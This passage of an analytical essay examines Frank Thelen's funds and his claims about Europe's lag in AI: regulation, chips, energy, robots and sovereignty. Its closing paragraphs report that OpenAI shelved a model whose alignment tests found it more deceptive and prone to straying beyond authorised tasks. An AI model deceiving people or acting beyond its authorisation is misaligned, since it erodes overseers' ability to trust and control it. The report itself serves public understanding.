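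Thelen's remark about the business plan explains why he backed the founders, but it does not answer the critics. Choosing a company for its founders is reasonable for an investor who puts in small sums and spreads the risk across more than thirty investments. The budget committee was deciding on a single company late in its development and had no other successful investments to offset the loss.

### The 10xDNA fund

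Thelen tried to apply the venture approach to the stock market. His 10xDNA fund opened in September 2021, and he said it could triple investors' money in four to eight years, which would require annual returns of 15 to 32 percent. The blog Value and Opportunity reported that the fund charged 1.8 percent a year, a performance fee and an entry fee of up to 3 percent, and that Thelen had promised to invest half of his own liquid wealth. The blogger predicted that the fund would miss its target and lag behind an ordinary Nasdaq index fund.

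Thelen's fund did poorly at first. In *How has Frank Thelen's fund been doing so far*, a user of the investment forum getquin put its loss at around 10 percent after four months, when the comparable American fund from ARK had lost almost 22 percent. ARK invests in similar companies, so the loss probably had more to do with that kind of share than with Thelen's choices. But Voss (2026) recalls in *DHDL-Investor Frank Thelen* that the bad period lasted for years, until the company merged the fund with another and renamed it TEQ Disruptive Technologies.

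Thelen and his colleague Marcel Vogler gave the Börsen-Zeitung an interview headlined, in translation, "We got to know the harsh reality of the stock market". The summary on Thelen's website, *Wir haben die harte Realität der Börse kennengelernt* (2025), describes how they hired experienced investors and replaced risky early-stage bets with discounted cash-flow analysis. This method values a company by the cash it will probably earn, counting later earnings for less. In 2021 the fund's website had made fun of investors who cared about cash flows and balance sheets.

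Results have since improved a lot. The fund gained 35.8 percent in the twelve months up to June 2025 (*Fonds der Woche* (2025)). On 8 June 2026, easybank's *TEQ* (2026) showed gains of 28.7 percent over one year and 17.3 percent a year over three years, before any entry fee. The three-year gain totals 61 percent, so to have tripled by then, the fund would already have had to be up about 86 percent in June 2023, during what Voss describes as its long dry spell. It had therefore not tripled, and under the longer version of the promise it has until September 2029 to do so.

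Thelen's method of backing people and ideas can work in a start-up's first funding round, when an investor can question the founders at length and buy in at a low price. With a listed company, however, all investors see the same information, and the share price already reflects considerable optimism.

### The AI fund

TEQ Capital's newer product is an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that tracks an index Thelen's team designed. The index includes around 90 companies that the team expects to profit from general AI, which Deutsche Börse (2026) defines as AI that can apply knowledge flexibly across many intellectual tasks at a human level or above. TEQ Capital set up the fund in November 2025, and exchange trading began on 15 January 2026.

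Its factsheet (Hauck & Aufhäuser, 2026) puts 10.0 percent of the holdings on 19 January in Europe, with 4.6 percent in the Netherlands, 2.3 in Germany, 1.9 in Ireland and 1.2 in France. Most of the Dutch share was the chip-machine maker ASML. Another 4.8 percent was listed as "other" and may have included a little more from Europe. The United States made up 66.9 percent. In the spring, the breakdown on DivvyDiary's *TEQ* showed the named European countries at 9.1 percent in total and the United States up to 70.1 percent.

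A German saver who put 100 euros into Thelen's AI fund in January therefore bought about 67 euros' worth of American shares and 2.30 euros' worth of German ones. This fits his view that others lead in AI. But it does nothing to ease the shortage of growth capital, and an ETF of European shares would do little more, because ETF investors mostly buy existing shares from other investors, which brings the companies no new money, and start-ups like Mistral are not listed on the stock exchange.

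Thelen advertises two very different returns:

| Investment | Period | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Index behind the ETF | since the index began | 82.2% |
| The ETF itself | from listing to mid-August 2026 | about 34% |
| An ETF on the MSCI World index | same months | about 16% |
| The ETF itself | from €25.00 on 7 January to €34.97 on 28 October 2026 | 39.9% |

The first figure comes from a LinkedIn post, the next two from his website's summary of a Capital article, *KI-ETF von Frank Thelen* (2026), and the closing price from Trackinsight's *TEQ* (2026).

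Most of the difference between 82 and 34 percent must come from the starting date. Thelen's post doesn't give one for the index, but if both figures end on the same date, the index had already risen by about 36 percent (1.822 divided by 1.34) before the ETF was listed and investors could buy it. Fees explain much less, since the fund charges 0.69 percent a year, or less than half a percentage point over seven months. The ETF also holds some cash and can't copy every change in the index at the same moment and price. Thelen mentions such tracking errors, but their effect is also smaller.

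The fund returned twice as much as the world index, which is a good result, but this was over a period of less than a year when AI shares did well. Its price had also fallen back from a high of 38.30 euros. Few investors have joined so far, and the fund held 17 million euros in late October.

### Scanbot and Thelen's own interests

In 2025 Thelen and his partners sold Scanbot SDK to the American software firm Apryse for just under 100 million euros. The company came out of the failed document app doo. It had stopped relying on its own app and supplied scanning software to companies such as Deutsche Telekom, Deutsche Bahn and the insurer AXA. Thelen had already sold ip.labs to Fujifilm, so both companies he built and sold have gone to buyers outside Europe.

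Scanbot's sale to an American company is somewhat inconsistent with Thelen's wish for European champions. In 2014 he had preferred to build something new rather than move his team to Silicon Valley, but in 2025 the product went to an American company. However, a scanning software supplier worth less than 100 million euros was unlikely to become a champion, and investors need the proceeds from sales to fund new companies. A high offer from a suitable buyer could explain the sale equally well. The sale would illustrate the problem he describes only if no European buyer had been willing to pay as much, or if Scanbot had sought growth capital in Europe and failed to find it.

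His investments at Freigeist fit the call for champions better. The firm was among the first investors in RobCo, a Munich robotics company now valued at more than a billion dollars, according to the *Newsroom* on his website. Small early investments like these help companies get started, but others have to fund the expensive years that follow.

Thelen also earns money when people are optimistic about AI. TEQ Capital manages more than 110 million euros, and its fees grow with that sum. The ETF's 0.69 percent fee on 17 million euros so far brings in only about 117,000 euros a year, which several firms share. He has more at stake as an investor. He put a million euros of his own into the ETF at the start, nearly all of the 1.02 million euros (40,000 shares) in the fund on 19 January. If he has kept all his shares, they were worth about 1.4 million euros in late October. He has also sold his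 Bitcoin, mainly because he fears quantum computers could break it, and he sees better opportunities in AI.

None of this makes his forecasts wrong, and investing his own money suggests that he believes them. But when he calls general AI humanity's greatest invention, as in *General AI von morgen* (2026), he is also describing the product he sells. Thelen has applied similar scrutiny to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. When Altman warned of losing control over AI, Thelen dismissed the warning as mainly about money, because Altman was preparing a stock-market listing and "we need to slow down" sounded better than "we need to save money".

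## Regulation, chips, energy and robots in Thelen's argument of 2025 and 2026

Thelen presented the current version of his argument in two appearances in early 2026. At the Open-i congress in Zurich in April, he said that Europe was regulating itself "zu Tode" (to death) and thinking too small, while China and the United States were moving ahead with concrete plans. He expected rare earths, energy and chips to decide the economic contest, according to the summary on his website, *Die nächsten fünf Jahre werden verrückter, als wir denken* (2026). In his earlier ELO interview, he had treated computing capacity as unlimited.

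In February he had said on the German podcast "ungeskriptet" that humanoid robots were fully developed and that companies now only had to scale up production, according to his newsroom's summary, *Podcast „ungeskriptet": KI übernimmt schneller, als wir bereit sind* (2026). He also said that AI could already do most traditional office work. In a LinkedIn post on his *Newsroom* page, which he labels as an advertisement, he describes an AI agent that checks a start-up's numbers and prepares three critical questions before he meets the founders.

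### The AI Act and older rules

Other prominent figures share Thelen's complaint about regulation. Siemens chief executive Roland Busch considers AI the biggest technology bet in history and fears that too many rules from Brussels will leave Europe behind, as ntv's *Siemens-Chef warnt Brüssel vor KI-Überregulierung* (2026) reported. Thomas Jarzombek, state secretary at the digital ministry, made the same criticism in Rhein-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär* (2026) and warned that Europe could become a spectator.

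The most obvious target is the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their makers have to document the training data, control risks and allow a human to intervene. General-purpose models like Mistral's have separate rules. The law applies in stages:

| Date | What applies from then on |
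|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | No duties yet, but the law is in force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the other provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on apps that make fake nude images of people |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as recruitment (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as lifts (originally August 2027) |

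The last three dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). According to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026), the EU delayed key provisions after companies complained that these rules could hinder innovation. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were also late.

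These dates make it hard to blame the AI Act for Europe's lag. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than two years before the Act's first duties applied, and Aleph Alpha gave up on the largest models five months before they did. By 2020, Thelen himself already considered the internet and the cloud lost to Europe. The Act could have deterred investors before it applied, but the European Commission proposed it only in April 2021, too late to explain why Europe had no company like Google or Amazon to pay for AI research.

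The timetable does support a narrower complaint about uncertainty. The amendment took effect only six days before the first high-risk duties were due, so careful companies had to prepare for a deadline that was then postponed by 16 months. Early in the year the Expert Commission on Research and Innovation (EFI), which advises the German government, had warned that such uncertainty slows innovation and leads to bad decisions. EFI's chapter on AI, *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa* (2026), is the most detailed official test of many of Thelen's claims.

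EFI finds more fault with the GDPR, the privacy law that has applied since 2018 and that Thelen attacked in his ELO interview. American labs usually train their models on public internet data and accept the risk of lawsuits. In Europe, it is unclear whether developers may use Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. German researchers delayed some models by several months because of legal concerns and then released them only for research, so companies could not build products on them. EFI finds it almost absurd that American companies successfully sell models in Europe whose training did not comply with the GDPR. Thelen was right that the law can put European developers at a disadvantage.

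Others expect similar damage. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to Germany's Christian Democrats, argues in *Europas digitale Innovationskraft im regulatorischen Korsett* that the risk of large fines deters companies from trying new business models. In October 2026 the Munich economic institute ifo warned that Germany could lose much of the value it might gain from AI if access to training data became more restricted, according to the news report *Ifo* (2026). We can't tell from these claims how much of the existing gap is due to the GDPR. Mistral has built large models under the same law, so the law makes the work harder but doesn't prevent it.

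Some of the obstacles that EFI lists have little to do with AI law. A start-up that expands across Europe faces different rules in each country. German employees who receive shares in their company may owe tax on them when they change jobs, even if they can't sell them yet, which makes it harder for start-ups to attract good people. To address the differences between national rules, EFI proposes a common European legal framework for companies, the "28th regime". Since this would be an additional EU law, "less regulation" oversimplifies what start-ups need.

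Others reject the diagnosis. An opinion piece in Carnegie Europe's *Taking the Pulse* (2026) denies that red tape has exploded and blames an export-led growth model that American tariffs and Chinese competition have undermined. Project Syndicate's *Europe’s Tech Firms Need Regulation to Grow* argues that strict, well-enforced rules could weaken the dominant technology companies and make room for challengers. That is plausible for app stores and cloud contracts, where a dominant company can lock out rivals, but such rules would not give a European lab the chips to train a better model.

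### Computing power and electricity

The evidence for Thelen's emphasis on chips and energy is stronger. In 2025, EFI counted computing capacity equivalent to about 26,000 H100 chips, sold by the American company Nvidia, in Germany's publicly documented large data centres. The United States had roughly six times as much capacity as China, and European countries were orders of magnitude behind. The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's large data centres, so they indicate proportions rather than exact totals.

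The German Economic Institute (IW), which is close to employers, reports a smaller gap. According to *Die KI-Baustellen der EU* (2026), published by its information service iwd, Europe's total data-centre capacity in 2024 was a third of America's. The two findings are compatible because the IW's figure includes ordinary data centres, which store company files and run websites. Europe has a fair number of those but few that are equipped to train large models.

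The EU published more AI research than the United States in 2024 and has more AI companies than China. EFI counted 9,709 AI companies in the EU in February 2025, compared with 4,500 in China and 21,719 in the United States. But according to the IW, EU companies developed only one relevant new model in 2025, while American companies developed 43. EFI uses a broader count and finds 24 important EU models from 2023 to 2025, but the United States and China are far ahead on that measure too. China's lead over the EU with fewer than half as many AI companies suggests that Europe mainly lacks large, well-equipped companies.

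Germany also makes poor commercial use of the computers it has. The public supercomputer centre in Jülich alone has about 24,000 H100 equivalents, but EU state aid rules allow private companies to use such publicly funded machines only for early-stage research, before they compete in the market. These rules support Thelen's argument better than the AI Act does, because they directly limit companies' access to scarce chips.

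The EU wants to build five "AI gigafactories", data centres that each have the computing power of about 100,000 H100 chips. Each would cost three to five billion euros, and governments would pay up to 35 percent. EFI doubts that the plan is sound. American companies such as OpenAI and Google fill their own data centres, but Europe has no customers of that size. The chips last only three to five years, so the operators would soon have to replace them and might then ask for more subsidies.

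Electricity is expensive in Germany and can make up half of a data centre's running costs, but those costs exclude buying the chips. Cheaper electricity would help, but it would not make up for a lack of capital. If each of a gigafactory's 100,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site would use about 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A price difference of five cents per kilowatt-hour would then add about 60 million euros a year, compared with 800 million a year for an investment of four billion euros spread over five years.

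The wait for a grid connection is probably the bigger problem. EFI writes that German data centres wait up to seven years on average, longer than those in other countries. France and the Nordic countries have cheaper, cleaner electricity and spare grid capacity. Europe could therefore solve much of its energy problem by building data centres there, although German politicians who want a gigafactory at home would like this less.

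Chips are harder to replace. Nvidia has over 80 percent of the market for the graphics processors that most AI developers use, and much AI software works best with its programming platform, CUDA. The main alternatives are also American. In November 2025 President Trump said he wanted to stop Nvidia from selling its newest processor abroad.

Meeting the EU's goal of doubling its share of the world chip market to 20 percent by 2030, which Euronews (2026) called ambitious, would not necessarily end this dependence. A paper in the Bundestag's archive puts worldwide sales of all kinds of chips at 700.9 billion dollars in 2025. Europe could therefore sell far more car chips and still import all its AI processors. Its best protection is that chipmakers elsewhere depend on ASML's machines, which use optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf.

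Rare earths, the third item on Thelen's list, are metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets in electric motors. China refines most of the world's supply, and a commentary by the German Institute for Economic Research, DIW (2026), lists China's rationing of deliveries among the threats to Europe's economic model. Rare earths matter much less than chips for language models, but a robot with dozens of motors needs a lot of magnets.

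### Humanoid robots

Thelen told the Zurich audience that humanoid robots would become the world's biggest product. The robot maker Devanthro quotes him, without a date, as predicting that everyone will have one at home in five years.

Humanoid robots can already walk and carry boxes, but they are ready for a buyer only when they can work all day without constant help. If a robot handles 1,000 parts in a shift and succeeds 99 percent of the time, someone has to step in ten times. Engineers also still have to teach it each job. In an interview by Ciupek (2026), in *Data Factories*, Mladen Milicevic, head of the German company Unchained Robotics, said that AI helps with the training but a human usually has to demonstrate the task first. China has set up centres where people demonstrate tasks to robots on a large scale.

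Safety is another unsolved problem. A conventional factory robot stands behind a fence or stops when someone comes near. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power may make it fall on someone nearby. Four months after Thelen called the robots fully developed, Stockhausen (2026) wrote in *Der tote Winkel der Humanoiden* that humanoids have to detect people reliably before they can work in factories. The article describes Waveye, a Stuttgart company that is developing radar for this purpose.

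Tesla's experience is another reason for caution. Elon Musk had hoped Tesla would build about 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025. In late January 2026, shortly before Thelen's podcast appearance, he told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing significant work in Tesla's factories. Even Roman Hölzl, the founder of RobCo, in which Thelen's firm Freigeist has invested, talks about the industry's empty promises in Kipper's interview *So kontert Robco Chinas Roboter-Schwemme* (2026).

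Thelen is right that production of humanoid robots has begun, but Chinese companies such as AgiBot and Unitree made most of those sold in 2025. Worldwide sales were somewhere above 10,000, compared with more than half a million conventional industrial robots a year. Hölzl also has to compete with cheap Chinese machines, and he is expanding in the United States.

Germany's strength in robotics is in making parts. Schaeffler, known for its bearings, makes actuators, the motor units that move a robot's joints, and companies like Waveye could supply sensors. This partly supports Thelen's hope in 2023 that Europe's manufacturing skills would help it lead in robotics. A supplier can earn well from a boom without owning the leading brand. But Germany's carmakers have owned the brand and the customer relationship for a century, and if Chinese companies hold that position in robots, they can switch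 from German parts to their own as soon as theirs are good enough.

### What sovereignty requires at each layer

Companies and authorities that use AI depend on several layers of technology, and Europe's position differs by layer. EFI objects only to one-sided dependence on foreign suppliers. The European Commission also says it does not want isolation, as Digital Watch's *Weekly newsletter* reported in its coverage of the Commission's package of laws for chips, cloud services and AI.

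| Layer | What sovereignty would require | Europe's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A second source that Washington does not control | Almost complete dependence on American AI chips, but strong makers of chip machinery |
| Data centres | European operators and software, with enough electricity | Operators and sites available, little AI capacity |
| Models | A good model that users can keep running, and the means to train its successor | Mistral and some smaller labs, behind the leaders |
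| Applications | The ability to switch to another model quickly | Many providers, often with American models underneath |

Data stored in Germany can still be within the US government's reach. SAP and OpenAI plan to offer ChatGPT to German authorities through the Delos cloud, which uses Microsoft technology. EFI warns that the CLOUD Act, a US law, could therefore give American authorities access to the data. It also cites a case from May 2025 in which Microsoft, under pressure from the US government, blocked the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor. Microsoft has denied that it suspended services to the court itself.

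If a ministry rents a European model through an American cloud, a cut-off could stop the service the same day. If it runs an open-weight European model on its own servers, an American ban on chip exports would change nothing at first. The servers would keep working, giving the ministry a valuable three to five years to find replacements before its chips wear out. But Europe would still depend on imported chips, and during that time its labs would have trouble getting enough new ones to train better models.

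At the application layer, speed of adoption matters as well as ownership. EFI cites Eurostat figures that 26 percent of German companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 11.6 percent two years earlier. The IW puts the share of European companies with AI tools at about 80 percent, similar to the United States and China, so the surveys must be counting very different things. The IW also found that European companies take more than twice as long as their global competitors to use foreign AI technology in their own innovations. EFI therefore advises Europe to accept some dependence for now rather than wait for European products.

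### Germany's plan and the idea of a race

Digital minister Karsten Wildberger presented the government's answer, "KI-Nation Deutschland 2030", at its digital summit in November 2026. According to *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026), an analysis by the digital rights campaign group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, the plan has four aims: secure access to the world's best models, European models as a fallback, specialised models for industry, and research into new kinds of AI and chips that might let Germany leap ahead.

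The plan has the same urgency as Thelen's argument. It treats the next 12 to 18 months as especially important, the same period that the EU's AI envoy gave Europe to catch up. Wildberger also insists that Europe must close the gap with the United States and China. This demand, which Euronews' *Wildberger* (2026) carried in its headline, assumes that Europe still can. But a data centre that joins a seven-year queue for electricity will not help within 18 months. In that time, Europe could realistically change rules, sign contracts for foreign computing power and get more companies to use AI.

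Thelen would probably like the plan's goals better than its measures. The Zentrum found that most of the measures were already government policy and that the new ones lacked money or legal force. The plan hardly mentions EU laws such as the AI Act, so it barely addresses his main demand, less regulation. He also complains that Europe thinks too small, and planning for American models with European ones as a backup is cautious, though realistic given the shortage of chips.

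Wildberger divided the German debate into a "Team Yes", which wants to speed up so that the country can master the technology, and a "Team No". The Zentrum describes Team No as people who ask which direction Germany should accelerate in and whether it must imitate the American model at any price. They think society should set limits from the start because AI may directly harm other goals, whereas Team Yes would deal with such problems later.

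AI resembles a race in some fields more than in others. A hospital that adopts a good diagnostic system a year after an American hospital still gets most of the benefit, and the American hospital's head start does not harm its patients. But a state that relies on foreign AI for defence or cybersecurity may suffer lasting harm from being second. EFI notes that experts already see considerable economic and military advantages for countries with powerful models, and expect these to grow. The critics have a strong case about hospitals and offices, but they still have to explain how Europe should protect itself if others keep accelerating.

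### Thelen on calls to slow down

In 2026 several leaders of American AI companies called for slower development. The German government was sceptical and did not want a slowdown in Europe, according to *Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa* (2026). Schulzki-Haddouti (2026) reported in *Wie KI-Kontrolle den europäischen Mittelstand treffen könnte* that European companies were worried too. Europeans have reason to fear a slowdown that bound everyone equally, because it could preserve the American lead, but one that applied only to the leading labs would give Europe more time to catch up.

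Thelen dismisses Sam Altman's warning as mainly about money and suggests in the same LinkedIn post that OpenAI wants to cut its extremely expensive training runs before its stock-market listing. OpenAI does have a financial motive: The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* describes heavy losses and stalled user numbers, and reports that the company was leaning towards postponing the listing to 2027. But investors would expect rapid growth at a trillion-dollar valuation, so a promise to slow down could also lower OpenAI's price.

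OpenAI's conduct fits his explanation badly. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted safety chief Saachi Jain as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, so shelving it gave up sales without recovering that money.

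The decision shows that OpenAI had a concrete safety problem, which Thelen's post does not mention. It does not prove that OpenAI acted only out of concern for safety, because a company preparing to sell shares also has good reason to avoid a scandal over a deceptive model.
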